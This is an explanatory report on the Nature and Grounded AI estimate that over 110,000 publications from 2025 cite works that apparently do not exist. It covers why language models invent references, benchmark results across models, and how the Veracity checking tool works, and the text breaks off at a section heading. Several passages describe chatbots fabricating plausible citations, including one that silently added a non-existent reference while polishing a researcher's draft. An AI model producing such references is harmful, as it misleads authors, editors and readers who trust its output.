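# The Nature and Grounded AI estimate of invalid references in 2025 publications

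## What did the analysis find, and what is an invalid reference?

On 2 April 2026, *Nature* published a feature by Miryam Naddaf and Elizabeth Quill estimating that more than 110,000 of the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025 contain at least one reference to a work that does not seem to exist. *Nature*'s news team produced this rough estimate with Grounded AI, a British company that sells citation-checking software. According to The Slop's *tens of thousands of scientific papers now cite sources that dont exist*, the team analysed about 4,000 publications from five large publishers, confirmed at least one such reference in 65 of them, and extrapolated that share to a whole year's output. Language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, probably invented many of the missing works. *Nature* wrote that tens of thousands of publications "might include invalid references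 generated by AI", as quoted in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

Nick Morley (2026), Grounded AI's head of product, was less careful in *Large scale hallucinated citation problem in published literature*, a forum post of 3 April. He wrote that "hundreds of thousands of papers" were affected but gave no calculation. However, he was writing about "fake/frankenstein citations", which may include more than references to works that do not exist. Whether the two numbers conflict depends on what each one covers, so the terms need to be defined first.

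### What references are for, and how anyone finds the work

A reference, which many researchers also call a citation, is an entry in a publication's list of cited works. It credits whoever had the idea and lets readers check the claim. Ansorge (2026), in *From existence checking to semantic auditing*, treats these two purposes as the basis of honest scholarship. Cohen and Yagel (2026), in *Did you cite your sources?*, explain what references do in each section of a medical paper. In the introduction, references show what researchers already know and why the new study is worth doing. In the methods, they justify a borrowed questionnaire or statistical technique. In the discussion, they allow the new result to be compared with older ones. A results section usually needs few references, except in a review article, where the cited studies are the data and an invented reference can amount to an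 invented data point.

Readers find a cited work through the metadata in its reference entry: authors, title, journal, year, volume, pages and, for most recent articles, a DOI. A DOI (digital object identifier) is a unique code that a publisher or repository assigns to a work. It has two parts, separated by a slash. In 10.1136/bmj.j2449, the first part belongs to the publisher of the medical journal *BMJ*, and the publisher chose the second. Looking up a registered DOI in a browser leads to the work's page, even after the journal moves its website, as long as the publisher updates the record.

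Crossref, the registry where publishers deposit DOIs, metadata and reference lists, holds most of those records. Fact-checkers can use software to check whether Crossref has a record of a cited work, and to read the reference lists of a great many publications there without opening the publications themselves. But many older books, theses, reports and small journals have no DOI, so a work's absence from Crossref is weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

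PubMed Central, which the US National Library of Medicine runs, and its European counterpart, Europe PMC, are large repositories of open-access biomedical articles. Software can search the full texts in both. For example, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led an audit that checked almost 2.5 million PubMed Central papers for fabricated references.

### From slip to invention

Faulty references are much older than language models. Topaz told the Chinese journalist 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that traditional errors came from carelessness, such as a wrong page number or a claim attributed to the wrong paper, but involved a real article, while references invented by AI have no article behind them. *The fake citation landscape*, Morley's article in the trade magazine *Research Information*, describes "a blurry continuum" between real and fake references and illustrates it with examples from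 published papers.

The most innocent kind of invalid reference is a real paper with a bad DOI. For example, a dentistry article cites a trial by Miranda, Hoeppner, Garbelini and colleagues, published in *Clinical Oral Investigations* in 2022, that tested whether LED light reduces the tooth sensitivity caused by bleaching. The trial exists, but the DOI printed beside it is invalid. A language model may have garbled the DOI, but a typist or software that misread a page could have done the same, and some DOIs go out of use when a journal changes hands. Nobody can tell from the reference alone which of these happened.

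Another kind of invalid reference cites a real paper but names the wrong journal. Kramer and Boelk studied conflict in families with a relative in hospice care, and a 2025 article lists their study as published in a journal of social work in end-of-life and palliative care. It appeared in the *Journal of Pain and Symptom Management*. The wrong journal fits the subject well, arguably better than the right one, so a reader has little reason to question it.

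A stranger case is a real paper credited to the wrong people. Guénantin, Briand, Capel and colleagues published a study in *Diabetes* in 2017 on growing human beige fat cells from stem cells. A later article cites it with the correct title, journal, volume and first page, but credits it to Gofflot, Chartoire and Vasseur. Those three are real researchers who published together in *Cell* in 2007, on gene activity in the brain. The reference combines the author line of one paper with the rest of another. Grounded AI calls this a Frankenstein reference, meaning one assembled from parts of several real works. An ordinary typing error is unlikely to produce one, though a muddled reference library on the citing author's computer conceivably could.

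In more extreme cases, the cited work itself does not appear to exist. For example, one medical article cites a paper by Zhang and four co-authors on needle biopsies of suspicious thyroid nodules, supposedly published in *Cancer Cytopathology* in 2020. The reference's DOI works but leads to a completely different article.

In the most extreme cases, the cited work does not exist. Morley's example credits "Momentum-space topology in materials" to T. Holder and others in *Nature Communications* in 2021. A Tobias Holder has published in that journal on related topics, but the journal has no such paper, and a wider search for the title finds no close match. A physicist who knew the field would probably not notice the problem, because the author, topic and journal fit together.

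Morley works for a company that sells a remedy for these faults, and he found all his examples with its product. The examples are good evidence that each kind of fault gets through peer review, but they don't show how common each kind is.

### A fake reference, part by part

A single example shows why readers miss such entries. *Accuracy of Chatbots in Citing Journal Articles*, a 2023 study, prints several references that OpenAI's GPT-4 produced and fact-checkers found to be fake. One is for "Implementing learning health systems in the UK NHS", by Kesselheim AS and Cresswell K, in the *BMJ*, 2017, volume 357, article number j2449, with the DOI used as an illustration above.

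The reference names as authors Aaron S. Kesselheim, a Harvard professor who writes on medicines policy, and Kathrin Cresswell of the University of Edinburgh, who studies computer systems in hospitals. Researchers like them publish in the *BMJ*, a British journal that constantly covers the National Health Service. The title correctly uses the term "learning health system", which means one that feeds data from its own patients back into their care. Volume 357 belongs to 2017, and the journal's article numbers from that year begin with the letter j. The DOI starts with the publisher's real prefix and ends with the article number, as *BMJ* DOIs of the period do. An editor who checked all these conventions would find nothing wrong, because the details are consistent with one another, and would discover that the reference is invalid only by trying to open the article.

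Fake references with less detail are in one respect harder to disprove. The same study prints examples from the older GPT-3.5 that contain little more than a surname, a title, a journal and a year. Without a volume or page number, a reader can't check that page of the journal and find something else there.

Topaz researches AI in health care and knew about hallucination, the usual word for plausible but false output from a language model. When he used a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal, he checked all the references. He missed one that the chatbot had added for a work that did not exist, and the journal's editor queried it.

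### Why a working DOI does not settle the matter

Requiring a DOI for every reference and testing whether it works is a flawed remedy, as the thyroid and dentistry examples show. Several readers proposed something similar in the comments under the Retraction Watch report. An experiment at Deakin University in Australia quantified the problem.

Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write six short literature reviews on mental disorders and then traced all 176 references by hand. They judged 35 of them fabricated. Of these, 33 had a DOI, and 21 of those DOIs led to real but unrelated articles. The other 12 did not work. A checker that tested only whether a DOI works would have passed most of the fabrications.

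A stricter checker that rejects any reference whose DOI does not lead to the cited work would catch all 33 fabricated references. But it would also reject 51 of the 141 references to real works, because they had wrong or invalid DOIs, the most common fault in that group. These figures come from one model's unedited output in June 2025. Published papers will have different proportions, but the same reasoning applies to them.

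Morley concludes that a valid DOI is "necessary" but "not sufficient". He is right that it is not sufficient. It is necessary for a reference with a DOI to be fully correct, but not for the cited work to exist, as his own dentistry example shows. Stronger evidence comes from comparing the metadata registered under the DOI with the title and authors in the reference. If they match, the work exists. If they don't match, or the DOI doesn't resolve, something is wrong and the checker still has to search for the title.

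One reader who commented on the Retraction Watch report argued that publishers and repositories often add DOIs with software that looks for the nearest match, and that this software sometimes attaches a real DOI to a fake reference. This is an untested conjecture. If it is correct, some working DOIs on references to non-existent papers were added by the publishing system rather than by the author or a chatbot.

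### Invalid, fabricated, or merely wrong

An *invalid reference* is a reference to a work that does not seem to exist, whatever the cause. "Seem" is necessary because nobody can prove that a paper was never written; they can only search until further searching looks pointless. Linardon and colleagues began with Google Scholar, then searched for the full author list, then for the full title, and repeated the process in Google, Scopus, PubMed and WorldCat. Finally, they checked the journal volume and issue where the work should have been and searched the publisher's site. Morley recommends the same last step and warns about translated titles and journals that are hard to obtain.

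A *metadata error* is a wrong detail in a reference to a work that exists. The dentistry trial and the hospice study fall in this category. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, a 2026 test of chatbots on questions about a skin disease, makes much the same distinction. It labels a reference "hallucinated" only if there is no identifiable publication, and "inaccurate" if the publication exists but a detail is wrong.

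Such rules give different results for the reference that lists the wrong authors for the beige-fat paper. Under the rosacea study's rule it is merely inaccurate, because readers can identify the original and a wrong author name is one of the listed faults. Linardon and colleagues accepted a reference as genuine if its title and authors both closely matched a real publication, so on a strict reading this one would not count as genuine. Under the definitions given here it is a metadata error, because the work exists and a reader can find it, whereas a Frankenstein reference whose combined parts match no actual work is invalid. Two careful teams could therefore classify the same references differently and report different totals.

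A *fabricated reference* is an invalid reference that a language model or a person made up. Investigators can seldom tell this from the reference itself, so they have to infer it from patterns. An invalid reference could also be a real one with so many details miscopied that no search recovers the original. Whether AI was involved is a separate question from whether the cited work exists, because language models also often make ordinary metadata errors when citing real works. In the Deakin experiment, 64 of the 141 real works that GPT-4o cited had at least one wrong detail.

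"Fabricated" also does not imply that the author meant to deceive. Ansorge calls completely fabricated references "deliberate fraud", which is too strong for someone who pasted in a chatbot's list without checking it. Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at the publisher PLOS, told Retraction Watch that the definition of research misconduct includes intent and that PLOS does not automatically class fabricated references as misconduct. Topaz thinks many of the cases he found are honest mistakes by people who did not verify what the software gave them.

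An *unmatched reference* is one for which an automated search finds no corresponding work, though the work may be real. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing-education papers, combined a large automated analysis with manual checks and found that most of the suspicious-looking references were metadata mismatches, legitimate variants or everyday irregularities. Counting every unmatched reference as fabricated will therefore give a number that is far too high.

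None of these terms covers a reference that is correct in every detail but does not support the sentence it follows. Ansorge, a water researcher, gives the example of a published paper that cites a 2024 article for the term "virtual water", which John Anthony Allan introduced in the 1990s. A search for non-existent works cannot detect this kind of misuse, which Ansorge thinks is far more common than invented references.

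## Why do language models invent references?

A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each step, it uses all the text so far to compute how likely each possible token is to come next. Software then picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities come from training, which adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts a huge body of text well. That text includes many journal articles with reference lists, so models reliably reproduce the form of a reference. But a model contains no catalogue of papers, and unless it has a search tool, it doesn't look papers up.

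### How a model writes a reference

The invented *BMJ* article on learning health systems is an example of this. Nobody recorded GPT-4's probabilities for it, but the likely steps are easy to reconstruct. A question about health systems in Britain makes some surnames likelier than others. The names Kesselheim and Cresswell make a title about health policy or hospital computing likely, and that title makes the *BMJ* likely. Once the text contains "BMJ" and "2017", only four volume numbers are possible and the article number has to begin with j. Nothing in the text helps to predict the digits after the j, but GPT-4 generates them anyway, then repeats them in the DOI after the publisher's prefix. The details agree so well with one another because each token is a reasonable continuation of the ones before it.

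Language models generate correct and invented references the same way, one token at a time. If thousands of papers cite a work, the training text repeats its authors, title, journal and pages thousands of times, and the model assigns nearly all the probability to the right token at each step. If only three papers cite it, the probability spreads over fragments of similar works, such as a colleague's surname or the journal where most papers on the subject appear, but the resulting reference looks just as certain.

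Guillaume Cabanac, a French computer scientist known for exposing faulty papers, found a reference to his own work that fits this pattern. According to *Nature* (2026), the title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published. The reference listed *Nature* as the journal, and its DOI did not lead to the preprint. Cabanac immediately suspected AI. Most references name a journal, and few journals are cited as often as *Nature*, so it is a likely token to follow almost any scientific title.

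If this account is right, models should cite well-known works more accurately. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Niimi that found this pattern. Accuracy rose log-linearly with a work's citation count, so going from 10 citations to 100 helped about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

The Deakin experiment with GPT-4o is consistent with this. Linardon and colleagues chose three disorders that differ in how much researchers have written about them. GPT-4o fabricated 4 of 68 references on major depression, but 17 of 60 on binge eating disorder and 14 of 48 on body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with imagined flaws in one's appearance. For binge eating disorder, it fabricated 11 of 24 references in a narrower review of digital treatments, compared with 6 of 36 in a general overview. Across all three disorders,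 however, narrower reviews were not reliably worse.

Ten commercial models, asked for sources in four academic fields, produced 69,557 references. When more than three of the models cited the same work, the reference was accurate 95.6% of the time. Famous papers appear often in every model's training text, so several models can cite them correctly, but different models rarely invent the same reference.

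Some parts of a reference are easier to predict than others. In the earlier studies that Rao and Callison-Burch survey, models that cite a real work get the title right most often and the DOI least often, and volume and page numbers are also unreliable. Chelli and colleagues tested medical references in 2024 and found that only 16% to 20% of DOIs were accurate. The words of a title fit the topic and one another, so a model that has only partly memorised a title can still produce it correctly. The second part of a DOI is often an arbitrary string, and a model that has not memorised it exactly will produce a plausible string in the same format.

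### What experiments have measured

The best-known early figures come from Walters and Wilder, who asked ChatGPT in 2023 to write short literature reviews and then tried to find every work it cited. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. In the Deakin experiment in June 2025, 20% of GPT-4o's references were fabricated. That is no better than GPT-4's rate, but the comparison is loose because the two teams used different topics and rules.

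Hallucination rates vary widely between models. Xu and colleagues' 2026 GhostCite study tested 13 models and found rates from 14% to 95%, as Rao and Callison-Burch report. The ten commercial models mentioned above ranged from 11.4% to 56.8%, and newer models were not always better than the ones they replaced. A single "hallucination rate for AI" is therefore close to meaningless.

The group that audited PubMed Central also ran the most detailed of these experiments. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published biomedical papers. They asked 26 models, without web search, to supply the missing reference in full, including a DOI or a PubMed identifier (the number that the US National Library of Medicine gives an article). A program searched four indexes for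 every title, and people reviewed the near matches. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that none of the indexes contained, and only 14.9% were correct in every field the team checked.

The models fabricated between 10.2% and 98.4% of their references, with the highest rate from Ministral 3B, a very small model from the French company Mistral. Among models of different sizes from the same developer, the smallest always produced the fewest references that the team could verify. This may be because correct references depend on memorised text, and small models can store less of it, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of size.

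Even when a model named a real paper with a working identifier, it often got the authors wrong:

| Model | Responses naming a real paper with a working identifier | Of those, author list correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o | 47.1% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.4% | 21.6% |

The journal and year, by contrast, were right more than 95% of the time across all models. Faulty author lists typically had the correct first author but invented co-authors. One probable reason is that many reference styles shorten a long author list to the first author or first few authors and "et al.", so later authors appear far less often in the training text.

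Fifty of the 69 removed references were themselves published fabrications. Topaz and colleagues used them to test whether models repeat existing fabrications, and they rarely did. The titles the models produced bore little resemblance to the published ones, and the identifiers overlapped in 0.1% of cases, so most of the models' fabrications seem to be new. These fifty passages also make the test harder than it looks, because the sentence around a fabricated reference may make a claim that no real paper supports, in which case the best response is to supply no reference.

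Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the requests for references and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 14.9%, both on the stated grounds that they could not supply reliable bibliographic details. Every other model declined less than 3%. These refusals complicate the ranking, because they partly explain why Opus 4.8 had a record low fabrication rate of 10.2% of all responses. Of the references it did supply, 21.3% were fabricated. That is a higher rate than for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost always answered and fabricated 13.0% of all its responses.

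The wording of the request matters too. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, had four systems, including Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.1, write 36 academic-style documents under different instructions. Stricter citation requirements went with more invalid or inconsistent references, while looser instructions more often led to claims with no support at all. Such a small sample is suggestive at best, but the result makes sense. An instruction to cite a source for every claim creates places in the text where a reference is by far the most likely continuation, whether or not the model has memorised a suitable one. So a supervisor who tells students to make the chatbot "give proper references" may get more fabrications.

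### What search changes

A model with a search tool can write a query. Other software runs the query and adds the results to the text from which the model predicts the next word. The model can then repeat the correct title and authors from the results, which is much easier than recalling them. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) shows how well this can work. Its models received the records of real papers and chose which ones to cite. In the first round, at most 1.2% of any model's citations matched none of the records.

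However, a search tool only helps if the model uses it. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on questions about Thai law and checked whether the statute sections they cited existed. With search available, the 13 proprietary models and two downloadable models from DeepSeek invented almost none. But two smaller downloadable models, Qwen3-8B and OpenThai 2.0 Legal, were among those that rarely or never searched, and they invented about 19% of the sections they cited.

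Models that search the web still get details wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search on, the titles and first authors of 931 real papers and asked for each reference in BibTeX, a plain-text format that lists a reference's fields. The models filled in 83.6% of fields correctly, but only 50.9% of entries were entirely correct. Every request named a real paper, so these figures mostly reflect metadata errors, and the other 49.1% is not a fabrication rate.

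The errors also cluster within entries. If errors in each field were independent, 83.6% accuracy over eight or nine fields would leave fewer than a quarter of the entries fully correct. The actual share is twice that, because many faulty entries have several wrong fields. In one common pattern, the author, title and venue are all wrong, as they would be if the model had returned the record of a different paper.

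Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for papers published in 2025 and 2026 than for heavily cited papers. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the models rely on memory even when they can search. That is probably part of the explanation, but the newest papers were probably also harder to find online. GPT-5 got 59.7% of fields right for AI papers from 2025 and 34.6% for those from 2026. Memory can't explain that drop, because GPT-5's knowledge from training ends in October 2024, before either year.

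A more dependable method is to stop the model from composing the details. Rao and Callison-Burch wrote a program, clibib, that fetches a paper's published record, and had the models revise their entries against it in a separate second step. Fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and the revision made a correct field wrong only 0.8% of the time. When the models searched and consulted the records in a single step, the gain was smaller and the rate of new errors was 4.8%.

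Search also fails when the fake reference is already on the web. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) investigates a non-existent work attributed to the education researchers Williamson and Piattoeva. Papers apparently published in 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, cited it. Google Scholar creates entries, marked "[CITATION]", for works found only in other papers' reference lists, so a fake reference can get its own search result. A person or model that looks it up will then find an entry that seems to confirm that the work exists.

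A search tool can also return a real paper that does not support the claim. The research ethicist Mohammad Hosseini told Retraction Watch that AI-generated citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete are a "bigger and more important problem" than wholly invented ones. Better search could even make these errors harder to notice, because every reference would lead to a real paper.

### Are hallucinated references a thing of the past?

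Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026), a list of links published on 28 November, led with the heading "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". This is close to true for the best models on ordinary requests.

The most direct evidence comes from a Stanford University study, *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026), which repeated 50 well-known experiments on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. One was Walters and Wilder's, in which 55% of references were fabricated in 2023. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated a reference, though some other models still did. Queen and Zou class the old finding as "expired", which means that by September 2026 their trend line had fallen to a fifth or less of the original effect, in this case to 11% or less. The trend covers the whole panel, including small models, and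 the leading models are far below 11%. Turner (2026), in a post also called *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, reads the results as showing that the best current models are "at or approaching zero".

The Thai law test supports this. *NitiBench+* found that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra, without search, invented 0.2% of the statute sections they cited. Statute citations are simpler than paper citations because they need only a law and a section number, but Thai statutes are very unlikely to be a large part of any model's training text.

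Topaz and colleagues got very different results. The five of their 26 models that came out in 2026 fabricated 35.3% of their references. Part of the gap is due to age, since the newest model they tested dates from May and the field advanced a good deal between then and September. The tasks also differ. A model writing a literature review can choose what to cite and tends to choose famous works, which it gets right, whereas a model filling a gap in someone else's paragraph needs a paper on one narrow point. Queen and Zou say that hallucinations in niche subjects have become less common but have not disappeared, so the current models would probably do worse on Topaz's passages than on Walters and Wilder's prompts, though how much worse is unknown.

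Low error rates per reference also add up over a long list. Suppose a model invents 0.2% of its references and an author takes 50 from it without checking. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is invented is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰, or about 10%. Few authors take a whole reference list from a model's memory, but a publisher that handles thousands of manuscripts would still regularly see some with invented references.

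Many people don't use the best models, either. Without search, the 33 models in the Thai test invented 19,815 citations. More than four-fifths of these named a law that does not exist, and most of those came from two small models in Nvidia's Nemotron family. A researcher who runs a small model on a laptop, for privacy or to save money, is in much the same position as a ChatGPT user in 2023.

Published papers also lag behind the technology. Turner cites an article on student assessment that tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024. *PLOS One* received the article in December 2025 and published it in April 2026. Reference lists lag too, so papers published in 2025 contain references that chatbots produced in 2024 or earlier, and some references invented in 2025 will not appear in print until 2027. Even if every model stopped fabricating references today, counts of published fabrications would take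 a year or two to show it.

### How invented references get into manuscripts

*Nature* reports that surveys and related studies show researchers using language models to search the literature, write manuscripts and format bibliographies. Holzwarth and colleagues, whom Topaz and colleagues cite, estimated that 89% of biomedical papers published in late 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing. Most of those researchers presumably wanted help with their English and did not ask the models for sources.

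The most obvious route to an invented reference is that an author writes a sentence, feels that it needs a reference and asks a chatbot for one. Topaz's 69 passages imitate this situation. It is a bad way to use a model without search, because the request is narrow and is worded as if a suitable paper exists.

Reformatting references is also risky, though less obviously. When an author pastes in a list of real references and asks for another journal's style, the model writes a new list token by token, with the old one in view, rather than editing the old one. It usually copies accurately, but the new style may require details that the old list lacks, such as a DOI or the co-authors behind an "et al." A model without search can supply these only from memory, which is least reliable for co-authors and DOIs. An author who has read every cited paper could therefore still publish a reference with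 the wrong names.

Translation carries a similar risk. A model that translates a manuscript into English may translate the titles in the reference list too, so that a Portuguese article appears under an English title it never had. The work exists, but a search for the English title finds nothing. If the model also replaces the journal name with a more likely English one, even a careful reader may give up looking for the original.

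A chatbot can also add invented references when asked to polish a draft, which is how one got past Topaz himself. "If this is happening to me, an AI expert, what happens to other people?" he asked, as quoted in *AI hallucinations in research, legal filings, and books are growing*. The ten commercial models in the larger test produced references only when the prompt called for them, but a draft full of references is itself a strong prompt for more, since claims in such text are very often followed by references. These additions are harder to catch than references the user requested, because the user has to compare the whole reference list with the old one to notice that it has grown.

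## How does Grounded AI's tool check references, and who uses it?

Grounded AI sells software called Veracity that automatically looks up every work in a manuscript's reference list and flags references for an editor to examine. Editors see only the final list, so looking up each work is the surest way to find invented entries.

Grounded AI is a start-up in Stevenage, north of London. Joe Shockman, its chief executive and co-founder, works from Ashland, Oregon. Nick Morley, another co-founder, runs the product side and also uses the title "Chief Citation Checker". Northern Data Group's *Meet the startups* names a third co-founder, Konrad Rzezniczak, as chief technology officer.

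Northern Data, which gave the company computing power through a programme for start-ups, describes an early version of the product called "Veracity API". This proof of concept sat between an AI system and its users and checked the facts in the system's output. The founders planned to start with science and law, where references matter most, and later offer the technology more widely. Most of the customers they have since announced are publishers or companies that sell software to publishers.

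### One reference, step by step

One example that Morley says Veracity found is a reference in a 2025 Taylor & Francis article. It credits Jamaldeen, Tan, Healy and others with "Hearing loss in patients with chronic kidney disease: a review of current literature", in the *Journal of Nephrology*, 2022, volume 35, issue 1, pages 11–21. No such paper appears to exist. Grounded AI has not described how the software handled this entry, but *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) outlines the general procedure, and the rest is fairly easy to reconstruct.

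The software first has to find the reference list and split each entry into authors, title, journal, year and so on. This is difficult because journals arrange these details differently. For example, some put the year after the authors and others near the end. Naddaf and Quill found that some of the genuine references that Veracity had wrongly flagged were in styles the software failed to recognise. Hum, an American company that sells editors a product built partly on Grounded AI's technology, warns in its *Alchemist Review FAQ* that missing or altered content in a PDF can also affect the results.

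Next, Veracity searches scholarly databases and the web. The kidney reference, as Morley prints it, has no DOI, so the software has to search for the title and other details instead of looking up a code. Kathryn Weber-Boer of Digital Science, a London company that analyses research data, told *Nature* that missing DOIs make it hard for automated tools to identify the cited paper.

Veracity looks for an exact match and, if it finds none, takes the closest one. For the kidney reference, that might be another review of hearing loss in kidney patients. A checker then needs a rule for how similar the titles must be. If the rule is too loose, the checker will accept an invented title that resembles a real one as a slightly garbled reference, and if the rule is too strict, it will reject real works whose titles an author has translated or shortened.

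The software then compares the details and sorts the differences into major and minor issues. Major issues include a mismatched title or DOI, missing authors and an incorrect journal. A reference with a major issue is not necessarily invalid. The dentistry trial with a bad DOI and the hospice study credited to the wrong journal would both have major issues, but both works exist. The Deakin experiment showed that such cases are common in chatbot output. A count of references with major issues will therefore be higher than a count of invalid references, perhaps much higher.

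Finally, Veracity marks a reference as especially problematic if it can't find a work that should be easy to find, for example because scholarly databases index the journal. The kidney reference fits this description. PubMed indexes the *Journal of Nephrology*, so a search would almost certainly find a real review from 2022, though it might miss an old thesis or an article in a small regional journal.

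This rule is sensible because many unmatched references are real, but it has two weaknesses. First, it depends on the journal name in the reference, which may be wrong. If a chatbot has replaced the real journal with a more famous one, a real work will look especially suspicious. Second, the rule is less likely to catch a fabricated reference to an obscure journal, which is the kind a careful cheat would choose.

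Grounded AI has not said publicly which databases Veracity searches, how similar two titles must be to match, or how the software decides that a work should be easy to find. It also hasn't said which steps use a language model. This matters to editors who have to trust the result, because a language model can make mistakes when judging whether two records describe the same paper, while ordinary software that compares two titles gives the same answer every time.

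For *Nature*'s estimate, Grounded AI used these flags to rank publications by risk, and journalists checked the top 100 by hand.

### Retractions, relevance and self-citation

Veracity also checks for faults in references to works that exist. In August 2026, Hum said in its FAQ that its product ran six checks through Grounded AI, but it listed only five: whether the source is valid, whether it is relevant to the manuscript, whether its publisher has issued an editorial notice about it, whether the authors are citing themselves, and whether the manuscript's text cites it.

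The editorial-notice check is the simplest, because software can compare each cited work with a database of retracted papers. According to Hum, the check detects formal retractions. It would therefore probably miss an expression of concern, which is a journal's published warning that a paper may be unreliable.

The last check on the list can also help detect invented references. If a chatbot adds an entry to a reference list without a matching citation in the text, the mismatch reveals the addition before anyone searches for the work.

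Relevance is harder to judge. The software assesses whether the cited work's topic fits the manuscript, but a reference can look out of place for good reasons. Kim Eggleton, head of peer review and research integrity at the physics publisher IOP Publishing, writes in *Citation manipulation is on the rise. Here's how we're tackling it* (2026) that the cited work may use a related method or have a similar application, or that its title may be misleading.

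Grounded AI's partners also advertise a check on whether a cited source supports the sentence that cites it. SciFlow (2026), a Berlin company that makes academic writing software, promises only "signals" that a source may not clearly support a claim. The American software company Silverchair makes a stronger claim. *Grounded AI Partners with Silverchair to Bring Veracity's Citation Analysis* (Hansen, 2026) says that Grounded AI's tool evaluates whether cited sources "accurately support the surrounding claims".

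This would be the most valuable check if it worked well, because misused references are probably far more common than invented ones. It is also the hardest, because the software needs the content of the cited work, and for a paywalled article it may have only the abstract. Even the full text would not always be enough. If the 2024 article in Ansorge's "virtual water" example explains the term correctly, software that compares it with the citing sentence will find nothing wrong.

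Hum flags a manuscript if it has more self-citations than most published papers with a similar number of references. As Hum describes it, the comparison does not account for field. Eggleton points out that researchers in a small speciality naturally cite themselves a lot, because few other people work on the subject. Hum will presumably flag these researchers more often than it should.

Hum's product shows the results in three colours. Red means an editor needs to act, yellow marks possible problems such as doubtful relevance, and grey marks information such as self-citation. Red covers invalid references, known retractions and missing DOIs. Many real works have no DOI, so an editor in the humanities who treated every red flag as a sign of fabrication would accuse many honest authors.

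By December 2026, Hum's *Alchemist Review FAQ* no longer mentioned Grounded AI, and its list of checks had shrunk to source and metadata validity, editorial notices and DOI validation. Hum has not publicly explained the change, which may or may not mean that the two companies have stopped working together. The revised FAQ also warns that a reference the software cannot verify "is not automatically fabricated" and that a risk flag does not prove misconduct.

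According to both versions, Hum treats hallucinated references as a strong sign of AI misuse and does not try to detect AI-generated text, because the available detectors are unreliable and often accuse people wrongly. An editor can look up a suspect reference but has no similar way to check a detector's result.

### Who uses Veracity

Most public information about Veracity's customers comes from announcements by companies with something to sell. These announcements are decent evidence of who signed an agreement and when, but they contain almost no information about how many manuscripts the software has checked or what it found.

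On 5 May 2025, eWorkflow, which runs a manuscript submission system for journals, announced that it would use Veracity to screen every manuscript it receives. ALPSP (2025), an association of scholarly publishers, published the announcement.

The best-documented use is through Hum's product, Alchemist Review, which summarises a manuscript for editors, evaluates its references and answers questions about it through a chatbot. It grew out of a project between Hum, Grounded AI, IOP Publishing and IOP's partners in Purpose-Led Publishing, an alliance of three non-profit physics publishers. Hum supplied the content analysis and Grounded AI supplied the citation evaluation. In September 2025, Hum's marketing director, Simis (2025), wrote in *Spotlight on* that the early adopters included AIP Publishing, IOP Publishing, the American Physical Society and Oxford University Press. Simis also claimed,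 without giving data, that the product cuts decision times by 20% to 40%. The engineering society IEEE began a pilot the same month, according to Digital Scholarship's *IEEE Launches Pilot with Hum's Alchemist Review* (2025).

IOP Publishing has adopted Grounded AI's tool more widely than any other publisher. *IOP Publishing explores expanded use of Alchemist Review for editorial workflows* (ALPSP, 2025) reports that IOP agreed in December 2025 to extend Alchemist Review to most of the journals it owns. Eggleton told *Nature* that by April 2026 IOP was using Grounded AI's tool to screen submissions to all the journals it owns.

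A journal that uses such a product may not check every submission. Hum's FAQ refers to a "random sample" of manuscripts and explains how a publisher can have a suspicious manuscript analysed if it falls outside the sample. At least some of Hum's clients have therefore screened only part of their submissions.

In March 2026, SciFlow announced that it would build Veracity into its writing software during the year, which would bring the checks to authors rather than editors. The pilot customers would be the Max Planck Society and the Helmholtz Association, two large German research organisations. Writing software is a good place for a checker because an author who learns about an invented reference while writing can remove it, and nobody has to work out whether it was an honest mistake.

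The Beilstein-Institut, a German foundation that publishes open-access chemistry journals, has also adopted Veracity. Its scientific director, Wendy Patterson, calls the tool "semi-automated" quality control, and editors still examine what it flags. Knowledgespeak's *Beilstein partners with GroundedAI to strengthen citation verification* reports a total of eleven customers, all publishers or software vendors.

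That number understates how many journals Veracity could reach, because a single software vendor can serve thousands. On 29 September 2026, Grounded AI and Silverchair announced plans to add Veracity's results to Silverchair's submission system, ScholarOne Manuscripts. More than 9,000 journal sites use ScholarOne, according to Dimensions, a research database whose owner also sells an integrity check through it. Editors will see Veracity's results next to the checks that ScholarOne already runs, whereas Alchemist Review has a separate dashboard. Busy editors are more likely to read a warning in the system they already have open. But the companies didn't say in the announcement how many of these sites will turn the feature on.

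### What a publisher has learned

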